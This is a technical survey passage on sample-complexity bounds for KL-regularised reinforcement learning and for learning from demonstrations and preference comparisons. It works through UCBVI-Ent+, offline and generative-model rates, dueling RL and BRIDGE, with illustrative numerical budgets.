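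ι = O( H⁵SA (log(SAH/δ) + SL) L / (λε) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L is logarithmic in the other quantities. The theorem assumes S ≥ 2 and λ ≤ H. Up to logarithmic factors, this is H⁵S²A/(λε). The second factor of S comes from a bonus wide enough to cover errors in the whole distribution of next states. It doesn't multiply log(1/δ), so demanding a very small failure probability costs less than the short form suggests.

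### How much faster the fast rate is

The idea of getting a faster rate from regularisation comes from *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023), earlier work by much the same group. The paper studies a learner that has no reward and tries to make its trajectories as unpredictable as possible. This is a regularised problem with a uniformly random reference and the unpredictability of the transitions as the reward. The paper's first algorithm, UCBVI-Ent, plans optimistically and stops when its gap bound is small, but it needs order H³SA/ε² episodes. A second algorithm, RL-Explore-Ent, first learns to reach the whole environment, then collects a batch of independent trajectories and plans from them. For regularised BPI it needs order H⁸S⁴A/(λε) episodes, and this was the first proof that regularisation can give a 1/ε rate.

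UCBVI-Ent+ improves on RL-Explore-Ent by a factor of H³S² and has no separate exploration phase. Its bound of H⁵S²A/(λε) is smaller than the older UCBVI-Ent's bound of H³SA/ε² only if λ is more than H²S times ε. With 88 states and a horizon of 20, H²S is 35,200. Since λ can be at most 20, ε would have to be below about 0.0006, when returns can be as large as 20. The bounds therefore establish a saving only when the learner wants a very accurate answer. These comparisons use proved bounds without their constants, and the algorithms themselves may behave differently.

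The penalty also does not reduce sample complexity if it is used only to find the best policy for the original reward. With a uniformly random reference, the regularised optimum can fall short of the original optimum by up to λH log A. Keeping this shortfall below ε requires λ of about ε/(H log A). Substituting that into 1/(λε) gives H log A/ε², which restores the 1/ε² dependence. Liu makes the same point about the sharper rates described below. A reference that resembles a good policy causes a much smaller shortfall and permits a larger λ, which is why the full procedure uses the cloned policy as its reference.

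### Linear MDPs

LSVI-UCB-Ent applies the same ideas to linear MDPs. LSVI stands for least-squares value iteration: at each step, the learner fits the d weights of the Q function by regression on all the transitions it has recorded. Its bonus is

B √( ψ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ ψ(s, a) )

where Λ_h is the sum of ψψᵀ over the recorded visits at step h, plus a multiple α of the identity matrix, and B is of order dH up to a logarithm. The bonus is large when the features of a state-action pair point in a direction that the data rarely contain. If every pair has its own coordinate, as in a finite MDP, the bonus is simply B/√(n + α). As in UCBVI-Ent+, the learner follows the optimistic policy except at one random step, where it tries the action with the widest interval.

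In the finite case, UCBVI-Ent+ can compute its gap bound from data because of an inequality that relates expected gaps under the true transitions to those under the observed frequencies. The authors say it is unclear how to adapt that inequality to linear MDPs. LSVI-UCB-Ent therefore plays a number of episodes T fixed in advance and can't finish early in an easy environment. It returns a mixture of all its optimistic policies, which draws one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The mixture's regularised value is the average of the policies' regularised values, so it is enough to show that the policies are good on average.

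The theorem gives T of order H⁵d²/(λε), the first fast rate for exploration in regularised linear MDPs, but the power of d appears to be too low. The last step of the proof bounds the log-determinant of a d × d matrix by log(T + 1), where T + 1 is an upper bound on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. A determinant is the product of all d eigenvalues, so the general bound is d log(T + 1). With that correction, the argument gives H⁵d³/(λε). The rate in the proof also has a constant factor of 65,536, so the formula is not practical for choosing T.

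### The exact rate when the learner can query any state

Liu found the best possible rate for a learner with a generative model, meaning a simulator that it can query at any state and action. The problem is discounted, and H stands for the effective horizon. The learner knows the rewards. If there are K state-action pairs, it needs order

KH³/(ε max{ε, λ}) + KH

sampled transitions, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is below λ, this is KH³/(λε), and when ε is above λ, it is KH³/ε², the rate without a penalty. A lower bound matches the main term as long as ε is at most of order min{H, H²/λ}. Some such limit is necessary, because under a very strong penalty the reference policy is nearly optimal before the learner has any data. Its regularised value is always within H³/(8λ) of the best.

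The algorithm, the simplest available, samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transitions, and solves the regularised problem as if the estimates were exact. The improvement is in the analysis. Earlier proofs added up the losses from the largest possible error in Q at each step, which gives a bound of order H⁴ for this algorithm. But the errors at successive steps are related because they include the effects of the same mistakes about later transitions. Liu bounds their combined effect along a whole trajectory, which removes a factor of H from the bound. The analysis of UCBVI-Ent+ also adds up worst cases step by step, so part of its H⁵ may come from the proof rather than the problem.

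Simulations agree with the theory. In a small MDP with H = 40 and four values of λ, the loss first fell like 1/√N, where N is the number of samples per pair, and then like 1/N once N passed about H³/λ². In the fast regime, the loss grew with the horizon as H^3.02.

This result does not carry over directly to online BPI, because the learner has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and some states may be hard to reach. The lower bound carries over more easily, because a learner with a simulator could imitate one that only plays episodes. However, it applies to discounted problems with the same transitions at every step. For online episodic problems, Liu's survey of known rates still lists H⁵S²A/(λε) as the upper bound and no lower bound that depends on λ.

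### Learning from a fixed dataset

Results for offline learners depend on coverage. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study Q-learning, which updates one Q value after each recorded transition without building a model of the environment. They assume that the regularised optimum visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the data do. Their first algorithm uses its estimates without pessimism and achieves a rate of 1/ε, but with a factor of e^(H(H+1)/λ), which is about 60,000 when H = 10 and λ = 10. Their second algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimates and removes the exponential factor.

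An exponential factor can arise even when the reference policy collected the data. At each step, the regularised optimum multiplies the reference probability of an action by exp((Q − V)/λ). If the transitions are deterministic, Q is the immediate reward plus the next state's V, so the intermediate values cancel in the product of these factors along a trajectory, leaving exp((r(τ) − V_{λ,1}*(s_1))/λ), which is at most e^(H/λ). If the transitions are random, the next state can be worse than expected, so the values no longer cancel and the product can be much larger.

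Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, replaces this step-by-step product with a bound on whole trajectories. If an event has probability p under the regularised optimum, its probability under the reference is at least

e^(−c₁H/λ) p^(1 + c₂H/λ)

for fixed constants c₁ and c₂. A strong penalty therefore ensures some coverage by itself, though events that are rare under the optimum can be much rarer in the data. For λ ≥ 1.4H, a pessimistic learner needs a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, with no assumption about coverage. When coverage is good and λ is in that range, the paper's upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors if the design of the dataset is fixed. This is almost the opposite of the range λ ≤ H in the theorem for UCBVI-Ent+, although the two papers define the horizon differently.

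Liu also shows that pessimism can still be necessary. When λ is small and many actions are rare in the data, a learner that uses its estimates without pessimism can lose a constant fraction of H, even if the data cover the regularised optimum well, whereas the pessimistic learner avoids this failure.

These offline algorithms do not solve online BPI, because they do not decide which episodes to play or when to stop. An online learner also needs less of their pessimism, since it can test an action whose value looks suspiciously high.

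### Greedy sampling in one-step problems

Online learners usually add a bonus to uncertain actions, as UCBVI-Ent+ does. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner does not need this bonus when each episode has a single step. For each prompt, the learner draws one response from its current policy and another from the reference policy, and an annotator compares them. The learner then refits its reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that maximises that reward minus the penalty. Its total loss on this regularised objective over T rounds is of order log T, whereas the usual rate without a penalty is √T. The paper proves the same kind of result for preferences that no reward can represent.

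Greedy sampling works because the penalty limits how far the learner's policy can move from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best regularised policy takes each action between e^(−1/λ) and e^(1/λ) times as often as the reference does, so the learner keeps trying every action that might turn out to be good. However, the bound includes a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 for λ = 1 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

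The result covers only the one-step part of the online problem, where new states arrive whatever the learner does and there are no transitions to learn. In an MDP, the learner must act well enough to reach the later states. Even with deterministic transitions, the limit on the ratio for a whole trajectory rises to e^(H/λ), or about 490 million for H = 20 and λ = 1.

### What has improved for online learners

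The closest result to online BPI is *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers both MDPs and one-step problems. Its learner combines least-squares value iteration with an optimism bonus, and its regret for the regularised value over T episodes grows like log T. The average shortfall per episode is therefore of order (log T)/T, so it falls to ε after about 1/ε episodes, up to a logarithmic factor.

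Using the repetition method for ordinary BPI to turn this into a BPI guarantee would cancel the gain, because that method has to tell candidate policies apart to within ε, which takes order 1/ε² episodes. Returning a mixture of all the policies, as LSVI-UCB-Ent does, avoids this comparison if the regret bound holds with high probability. The learner would still have to fix T in advance, and the bound has an extra dependence on H.

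| Result | Access to the environment | Order of data or regret | Bearing on online BPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-Ent+ | Episodes | H⁵S²A/(λε) episodes | Solves it, with a stopping rule |
| *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* | Episodes | log T regret | Carries over through a mixture, without early stopping |
| Liu, generative model | Any state and action on request | KH³/(ε max{ε, λ}) transitions | A benchmark; the algorithm needs a simulator |
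| Liu, offline | Fixed dataset with coverage C | KCH³/(λε) transitions for λ ≥ 1.4H | Does not carry over |
| Hao and colleagues, with pessimism | Fixed dataset with coverage C | H⁷SAC/(λε) transitions | Does not carry over |
| Wu and colleagues | One-step episodes with comparisons | e^(1/λ) log T regret | Covers only H = 1 |

The best rate for online regularised BPI is still unknown. According to Liu, the 2023 paper on maximum entropy exploration conjectured that order H²SA/(λε) episodes are enough. A rough calculation from the generative-model results gives the same figure. When no trajectory can visit the same noisy pair twice, as in an episodic MDP whose transitions depend on the step, Liu shows that each pair needs only order H²/(λε) samples once the sample is large. There are HSA such pairs and each episode supplies H transitions, so the total is H²SA/(λε) episodes if the learner can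 spread its visits as evenly as a simulator could. The bound for UCBVI-Ent+ is larger by a factor of H³S, or about 700,000 for 88 states and a horizon of 20.

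## When the combination needs fewer samples than one source alone

To combine the sources in a finite MDP, Tiapkin and colleagues clone the expert, fit a reward to comparisons of the clone's trajectories, and run UCBVI-Ent+ on that reward with the clone as the reference policy. They set λ to about N^E ε/(SAH). Substituting this into the bound for UCBVI-Ent+, H⁵S²A/(λε), gives at most order H⁶S³A²/(N^E ε²) practice episodes. Whether this is fewer than one source alone would need depends on the size of the problem, the number of demonstrations and the quality of the expert.

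### One problem, several budgets

The figures below are for a finite MDP with 10 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 5 steps and a tolerance of 0.05. They come from putting these values into the published bounds and dropping all constants and logarithms, and do not appear in any of the papers. They are useful for comparing the bounds with one another, but would be much too small as real sample budgets.

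Suppose the horizon H is 5, the number of states times the number of actions, SA, is 40, and the target error ε is 0.05. Best-policy identification with observed rewards then takes H³SA/ε², or 2 million, episodes. Cloning a stochastic expert from N^E demonstrations loses √(SAH³/N^E) in value, so reaching an error of 0.05 takes 2 million demonstrations. When demonstrations are combined with preferences, the bound is 10¹¹/N^E episodes, provided N^E is at least H²SA/ε, or 20,000. This bound is below 2 million episodes when there are more than 50,000 demonstrations.

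| Method | Demonstrations | Practice episodes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPI with observed rewards | 0 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Cloning a random expert | 2,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Combination, fewest demonstrations allowed | 20,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,020,000 |
| Combination, same practice as BPI | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,050,000 |
| Combination, smallest sum | 316,000 | 316,000 | 632,000 |

With the fewest demonstrations allowed, the combination needs more than twice as many episodes as BPI. It needs fewer only when the number of demonstrations, N^E, exceeds H³S²A, which is 50,000 in this example. If demonstrations and episodes count equally, the total is smallest at about 316,000 of each. This smallest total, 2H³S^(3/2)A/ε, grows like 1/ε, while the totals for the other two methods grow like 1/ε². With a tolerance of 0.005, the combination would need about 6.3 million samples and BPI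 about 200 million.

This ranking can reverse when demonstrations cost more than episodes. If one demonstration costs as much as 100 episodes, the cheapest mix is about 32,000 demonstrations and 3.2 million episodes. This mix costs as much as 6.3 million episodes, three times the cost of BPI with observed rewards.

The condition N^RM ≥ ζSA/ε also requires about 120,000 comparisons, and producing the pairs takes another 240,000 episodes. This raises the smallest total to about 870,000 trajectories and 120,000 human answers. The paper's theorem on reward error has ζ² in place of ζ. With ζ², the learner would need about 18 million comparisons and 36 million episodes to produce them, and the combination would lose its advantage. The figure of 120,000 comparisons is justified for the Bradley-Terry model, but it may not be for other link functions.

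BPI with observed rewards can serve only as a benchmark when nobody can observe the reward. The reduction by Wang and colleagues works without demonstrations and needs the same 2 million episodes. It also needs about 410 million comparisons, even if the annotator compares single steps, where ζ is only about 5.

### A limit on the strength of the penalty

The smallest total in the table assumes that the published rate holds, but the rate's derivation places two conditions on λ that are both met only when λ = H. The theorem for UCBVI-Ent+ assumes λ ≤ H, while Tiapkin and colleagues need λ ≥ H to limit the harm from errors in the estimated reward. Their choice of λ, about N^E ε/(SAH), is 5 with 20,000 demonstrations and 79 with 316,000.

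The upper limit on λ matters because the learner's bound on its remaining gap contains a term of order H²ℓ(n)/n, which a stronger penalty does not reduce. The number of practice episodes needed therefore may not keep falling in proportion to 1/λ. A learner with plenty of demonstrations can still choose λ = H, but the bound on practice episodes is then H⁴S²A/ε, or 5 million, however many demonstrations it has.

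This weaker bound still grows like 1/ε. It falls below the 1/ε² bound for BPI once ε is less than 1/(HS), which is 0.02 here. At ε = 0.01, for example, it is 25 million episodes, compared with 50 million for the BPI bound.

The comparison could also change in the other direction, because nobody has shown that the bound for UCBVI-Ent+ is tight. If the conjectured rate of H²SA/(λε) is correct, learning with λ = H would require only about 4,000 practice episodes. The minimum of 20,000 demonstrations and the episodes used for comparisons would then account for almost all the samples.

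### Experts worth copying exactly

If the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning loses about SAH²/N^E, which falls to 0.05 at 20,000 demonstrations, also the minimum that the combined guarantee requires. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* states that with that many demonstrations from a deterministic expert, fine-tuning on a learned reward "would not improve upon the behavior cloning policy". The method of Rajaraman and colleagues, which copies recorded actions without smoothing, needs only about 5,000 demonstrations.

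A learner can often recognise this case before collecting comparisons. If, in each frequently visited state, the expert took the same action on every recorded visit, its policy is probably close to deterministic.

The same concession covers an expert that is exactly optimal but random. The paper cites the algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues for this case, and the bound of Foster and colleagues also gives a fast rate with high probability. Optimality, unlike determinism, cannot be checked from the demonstrations. For example, an expert that walks half the time and runs half the time produces the same actions whether or not walking and running are equally good.

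### A random expert that is nearly optimal

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives the remaining case as the reason for its method. With 20,000 demonstrations from a random expert, the general bound on cloning is √(5,000/20,000) = 0.5, ten times the tolerance ε. At the minimum number of demonstrations, this bound always equals √(Hε), so cloning alone seems to reach an error of only order √ε, while the combination reaches ε.

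But the general bound doesn't depend on how good the expert is, and the combined guarantee requires an expert within ε/15 of optimal. Such an expert rarely chooses actions much worse than the best one. In a one-step problem, an expert within ε_E of optimal takes an action that loses g compared with the best with probability at most ε_E/g. That action then adds at most g² × ε_E/g = gε_E to the variance of the action values under the expert's policy. Since g is at most H, this is at most Hε_E, so rare bad actions contribute little.

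The same reasoning extends to whole episodes. By the performance-difference identity, ε_E is the expected sum of the amounts that the expert's actions lose, step by step, against optimal play. The expected square of that sum is at most 2Hε_E, because the expected loss from any point onwards is at most H. The variance σ² in the cloning bound of Foster and colleagues is no larger than this expected square. Taking log K to be of order HSA, as for the random policies of a finite MDP, their bound gives

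V_1*(s_1) − V_1^{π^BC}(s_1) ≤ ε_E + √(2ε_E × H²SA/N^E) + H²SA/N^E

up to constants and logarithms. When ε_E is at most ε/15, order H²SA/ε demonstrations therefore bring the clone to within order ε of optimal. In the example, about 31,000 demonstrations reach a tolerance of 0.05, with no comparisons and no practice.

This is compatible with the lower bound of order H/√N^E for stochastic experts, which requires an expert with σ² of order H². Such an expert falls short of the optimum by order H.

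The guarantee with comparisons thus applies only once there are about as many demonstrations as cloning alone needs to be good enough. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, it doesn't show that the combination needs fewer samples than cloning for any expert it covers. Fine-tuning may still improve on the clone in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Demonstrations can provably reduce the practice needed when the learner observes rewards. Tiapkin and colleagues prove the same bound on practice episodes for that setting, without a minimum N^E. The useful range of N^E runs from H³S²A, where the combined bound drops below the BPI bound, to about H²SA/ε, where cloning suffices. This range exists only if ε < 1/(HS). For ε = 0.001, it is 50,000 to 1 million demonstrations, and 500,000 of them reduce the bound on practice from 5 billion episodes to 500 million. Here λ is 2.5, so the condition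 λ ≤ H also holds.

### A poor expert

Suppose instead that the expert falls 0.2 short of the optimum. Tiapkin and colleagues derive their guarantee from a bound on the returned policy's shortfall that includes the term 3ε_E, so it allows a loss of 0.6 even with unlimited data of every kind. The factor of 3 is a worst case, and the same proof with a larger λ gives 1/(1 − 2H/(3λ)) instead, which is about 1.07 when λ = 10H. This factor never falls below 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner improves on its expert.

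The strength of the penalty explains much of this. Since Q values lie between 0 and H, the best regularised policy for λ = H can raise the clone's odds of taking a better action by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, at each step. If the clone takes an action 1% of the time, the regularised policy can take it at most 2.7% of the time.

In the robot example, H = 2 and the expert walks first with probability 0.8. Even with the true reward and λ = 2, the learner raises this probability only to about 0.808. This reduces the expert's shortfall of 0.02 by less than 0.001.

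If the learner observed rewards, it could use a penalty weak enough to come within ε of optimal regardless of what the expert did. But the bound on the amount of practice would then return to order 1/ε², with worse factors of H and S than ordinary BPI, as it does with a uniformly random reference. If the reward is estimated, a weak penalty also lets the policy move to places where the estimate is unreliable.

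Comparing more pairs of trajectories sampled from the clone may not help either. If the robot's expert always runs, then after 20,000 demonstrations the clone walks first with probability 1/20,002. Only about 12 of the 240,000 trajectories in 120,000 pairs would start with a walk. Collecting more demonstrations makes the clone walk even less often.

### What both kinds of feedback reveal about the reward

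A poor expert can provide information about the reward if the learner knows roughly how poor it is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward. Knowing that an expert's policy is within t of optimal rules out every reward under which that policy would be more than t below optimal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, knowing the answer probability for a comparison determines the difference between the two returns. The rewards that satisfy a constraint form its feasible set, and combining kinds of feedback means intersecting these sets.

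The intersection of the two reward sets is never larger than either set, but it may still contain rewards that favour different policies. Lazzati and Metelli therefore choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards in the intersection. That loss measures how much the remaining uncertainty about the reward could matter.

To see the gain from combining demonstrations and comparisons, suppose again that the robot can also jump at the first step. The learner knows the transitions and that running has a reward of 1. Many comparisons have shown that walking is worth 0.5, but none included a jump, so the reward for jumping could be anything from 0 to 1. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss jumps half the time and walks otherwise at the first step, then always runs at the second. Its worst-case loss is 0.25.

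If we also have an expert who walks and then runs, and we know this expert is within 0.1 of optimal, then jumping is worth at most 0.6. Otherwise, the expert would fall more than 0.1 short. The safest policy now jumps one time in six, and its worst-case loss is 0.083. With the expert's information but no comparisons, the best guarantee is a loss of at most 0.1.

The demonstration limits how valuable an untried action can be, which comparisons from the same policy cannot do. It would also have prevented the earlier mistake in which maximum likelihood assigned jumping a reward of 1. But the learner must know a valid bound on the expert's shortfall. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumes such a bound in its theorem but does not use it to constrain the reward fit.

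Several poor experts can sometimes replace a good one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take demonstrators with different declared shortfalls from optimal, find the set of rewards consistent with each, and intersect those sets. Suppose one robot always runs and is at most 0.1 short of optimal, while another always walks and is at most 0.5 short. If the transitions are known and running has a reward of 1, the first robot's shortfall implies that walking is worth at most 0.5, and the second robot's implies that it is worth at least 0.5. Together, these bounds determine the reward exactly, and therefore the optimal policy, which is to walk and then run. Neither robot demonstrated that policy.

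Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result for discounted problems. It requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator be close to its declared limit under a correct reward and exceed that limit under the wrong one. The result is weaker when the declared limits are loose. For example, if the second robot's declared shortfall were 1 instead of 0.5, walking could be worth as little as 0.2, and always running might be the better policy.

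A new demonstrator is certain to rule out more rewards if its declared shortfall is below α/Z, where α is the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and Z is the number of pairs already visited. Rewards in this result add up to 1 over all pairs. A demonstrator that spends 20% of its time on new pairs when 100 have already been visited meets this condition if its declared shortfall is below 0.002. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less accurate demonstrators can also help.

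Adding a preference model may not preserve this information. Kim and colleagues construct datasets in which the intersection comes arbitrarily close to the correct set of rewards, while a reward fitted to a Bradley-Terry ranking of the demonstrations keeps a constant error. The ranking method optimises one overall score, so it can violate a constraint that the intersection would enforce. This result concerns rankings of demonstrations, so it does not contradict the convergence of maximum likelihood on independent comparisons that cover the relevant trajectories.

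For a poor expert, the most useful comparisons would therefore involve actions that the expert rarely takes. They could show that an alternative is better, while the expert's declared shortfall limits how much better it can be. Comparing two demonstrators shows how far one is behind the other, but not how far either is behind the optimum. None of these results shows how many demonstrations, comparisons and practice episodes are enough to return a near-optimal policy. Rob-ReL, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, has sample guarantees for the narrower task of estimating how much better one given policy is than another under the hidden reward.

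### Known lower bounds

Lower bounds give the least data that any method needs. In the example, the bound of Domingues and colleagues is 2 million episodes for a learner without demonstrations, and that of Rajaraman and colleagues is 5,000 demonstrations for a learner without practice or comparisons. The first bound applies even to a learner that knows the reward, so comparisons cannot reduce it if the episodes played to produce them are counted. Neither bound covers a learner that combines demonstrations with practice or comparisons.

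Practice can replace some demonstrations even without information about the reward. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a learner that tries to match the expert's value under every candidate reward. It lists an earlier algorithm for deterministic experts that needs order H^(3/2)S/ε demonstrations and H³S²A/ε² practice episodes. In the example, this algorithm reduces the demonstrations from 5,000 to about 2,200 but takes 20 million episodes. That exchange makes sense only if one demonstration is worth thousands of practice episodes.

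Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on both kinds of data. Their hard environment has a single important decision. The learner must find out which states are rewarded, which it can infer only from the expert, and which actions lead there reliably, which it can also learn by practising. With N demonstrations, returns between 0 and 1, and σ² now standing for the largest variance of the return, any successful learner needs at least order

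N ≥ σ²/ε² and K ≥ σ² (log|P|)² e^(−N)/ε²

where K is the number of interactions and |P| is the number of candidate transition models. More demonstrations therefore reduce the amount of practice that the bound requires.

However, the main term in the bound on K is weak, because its factor e^(−N) is already below 0.00005 at N = 10 and the first condition usually requires far more than 10 demonstrations. Another term falls more slowly, like exp(−N/(log|P|)²), and can keep practice necessary when the class of transition models is very large. The theorem also excludes comparisons, which would give a second way to learn which states are rewarded.

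The upper bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and if only one candidate is left, the learner needs no demonstrations. Comparisons could lower this bound by ruling out candidates before imitation starts, although going from a million candidates to a thousand only halves the logarithm.

In their experiments, practice made up for a shortage of demonstrations. With 64 expert demonstrations of a simulated humanoid, cloning scored 343, while their algorithm, which also practised without rewards, scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885. The gap was smaller for a simulated hopping robot, where cloning scored 2,857, their algorithm 3,451 and the expert 3,609. So practice can help when demonstrations are scarce, even if cloning would be sufficient with more of them.

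For comparisons without demonstrations, with M unbiased raters judging each pair, Shi and colleagues' full lower bound on regret over K episodes is of order √(dHK/M). Reaching an average shortfall of ε therefore requires at least order dH/(Mε²) episodes. Extra raters reduce the number of episodes but not the total number of answers, which stays at order dH/ε². These figures are not directly comparable with those for BPI because the shortfall here is in the probability of beating a reference policy.

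A search of work up to December 2026 found no lower bound for the full problem, which combines demonstrations, a fixed batch of comparisons and reward-free practice. It is therefore unknown whether any method could use 10,000 demonstrations from a random expert, half the minimum in the example, to reduce both the amount of practice and the number of human answers.

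## Choosing comparisons while learning

In Tiapkin and colleagues' method, the learner receives all its comparisons before it starts practising, and every pair comes from the cloned policy. A learner that picks its pairs while practising can focus them on what it hasn't yet learned. In the example where the sampling policy jumps in one episode out of 1,000, seeing 100 jumps takes about 50,000 pairs. A learner that can choose which policies to compare needs only 100 pairs, each with a jump on one side. However, an annotator usually has to stay available throughout training.

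### Comparing the most uncertain pair

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) study a learner with no demonstrations. In each of T rounds, it plays two policies for one episode each and receives one comparison. A known feature map turns each trajectory into d numbers, and the trajectory's return is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. In a finite MDP, one feature for each combination of step, state and action is enough, so d = SAH.

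Write φ(π) for the average features of policy π. The learner's uncertainty about the difference in value between two policies is

u_t(π, π') = c_t √( xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x ), where x = φ(π) − φ(π')

The matrix V_t is the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs already played, plus a multiple of the identity, and c_t is of order ζ√d up to logarithms. When the learner knows the transitions, each round goes as follows:

1. It fits the weights to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
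2. It keeps a policy π as a candidate unless some rival π' has an estimated value more than u_t(π, π') higher.
3. It plays the two candidates with the largest u_t between them and asks which trajectory was better.

With high probability, the optimal policy is a candidate in every round. Its estimated lead over any other candidate is at most u_t for that pair, and the error in that estimate is also at most u_t. Every candidate is therefore within twice the u_t of the pair the learner is about to play from the optimum. Summed over T rounds, these uncertainties are of order ζd√T, ignoring logarithms, and so is the regret. The average shortfall falls to ε after about ζ²d²/ε² rounds. With d = SAH, this is the number of comparisons that Wang and colleagues' reduction needs. If the learner must also estimate the transitions, it adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the bound gains terms that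 grow with S, A and H.

The third step searches over all pairs of policies, which is feasible only for the smallest problems. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) credits Wu and Sun (2023) with the first practical alternative for linear MDPs. Their learner adds random noise to its estimates and plays the policy that then looks best, so it explores without comparing all policies. Pavlovic and colleagues extend this idea to environments where rewards and transitions are smooth functions of the state and action. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T. At one moderate level of smoothness, the average shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/6), so reaching 0.1 takes about a million rounds, ignoring constants. *UBP2* (2026) also proves a sublinear regret bound, for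 a learner that plans with a learned model of the environment and uses its uncertainty to decide what to try. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this learner in most cases succeeded earlier than methods without such planning.

### Searching only near the expert

BRIDGE, the algorithm of Macuglia and colleagues, uses demonstrations to reduce the number of policies the learner must consider. It assumes the expert is optimal. It clones the expert's policy and estimates the transitions from N^E demonstrations, both by maximum likelihood. It then discards every policy that is too far from the clone and runs the search of Pacchiano and colleagues on the rest. The transition estimate keeps improving because BRIDGE pools the counts from the demonstrations with those from the online episodes.

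BRIDGE measures distance between policies by the Hellinger distance between their distributions over trajectories. Its square is

1 − Σ_τ √( P(τ) P'(τ) )

where P(τ) and P'(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the two policies. This is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. For two deterministic policies with the same transitions, it equals the probability that they choose different actions at some point in an episode.

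The policies that BRIDGE keeps form a ball around the clone, with radius

[ α + β (1 + √( H (1 + 2α/(γ_min √N^E)) )) ] / √N^E

where α² = 4S log(2A/δ) and β² = 4S²A log(2HN^E/δ). The ball contains the expert's policy with probability at least 1 − δ, and its radius shrinks like 1/√N^E. A radius of 0.3, for example, would leave the deterministic policies that depart from the clone in at most 9% of episodes. These policies agree in the common situations and differ in the rare ones, where the demonstrations provide little data, so comparisons can still be useful there. But if the robot's clone walks and then runs, every policy that changes either choice departs from it in every episode. The ball then contains no real alternative, and the learner has nothing to ask.

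The constant γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits a state-action pair at a given step. Macuglia and colleagues need it to be positive to bound how much more often the clone visits a pair than the expert does. Their learner also needs to know γ_min, or a lower bound on it, to compute the radius. γ_min is always positive in a finite MDP, but it can be tiny. If walking made the robot fall once in 1,000 episodes, γ_min would be at most 0.001, even though such falls would hardly change the value of walking. The cloning bounds of Foster and colleagues contain no such constant.

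The proved radius is too large to be useful with realistic amounts of data. In an environment with 5 states, 4 actions and 8 steps, with δ = 0.05, the radius stays above 1 until there are more than 100,000 demonstrations. Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the ball contains every policy until then.

### How much the regret bound promises

The main theorem for BRIDGE bounds the regret over T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, by order

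√T × √log(1 + T/N^E) + √T / √(N^E γ_min)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The number of demonstrations enters the first logarithm because policies in the ball have similar average features. The difference between the features of any two of them is at most of order 1/√N^E, so T rounds add only about T/N^E to the matrix V_t, and the uncertainties have less to add up to.

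Dividing by T gives the average regret:

√( log(1 + T/N^E) / T ) + 1 / √(T N^E γ_min)

Suppose first that there are many more rounds than demonstrations. With a million rounds and 1,000 demonstrations, log(1 + T/N^E) is about 6.9, while the corresponding logarithm without demonstrations is about 13.8. The demonstrations therefore reduce this part of the bound by about 30%, and the average regret still falls like 1/√T.

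When demonstrations far outnumber rounds, log(1 + T/N^E) is close to T/N^E and the first term becomes 1/√N^E. This is the slow rate for cloning a random expert, and it follows from the radius of the ball alone, regardless of which comparisons the learner requests. But the expert here is optimal, so cloning achieves the fast rate of 1/N^E. With 10,000 demonstrations and 1,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the bound for BRIDGE allows a total regret of 10, while playing the clone in every round without requesting comparisons would give a total regret of about 0.1.

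Between these extremes, the theorem lets demonstrations replace comparisons. For an average regret of 0.05, dropping all constants and the term with γ_min, the formula gives:

| Demonstrations | Rounds of comparison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 500 |
| 400 | 0 |

By the same crude estimate, cloning an optimal expert takes only 1/0.05 = 20 demonstrations and no comparisons. The bound for BRIDGE falls below the cloning bound only when T is larger than about (N^E)², and at that point demonstrations improve on comparisons alone by at most a logarithmic factor. The theorem supports Macuglia and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations provably reduce the regret of preference learning. But it shows a benefit from adding comparisons to demonstrations only when there are so many comparisons that they would nearly suffice by themselves.

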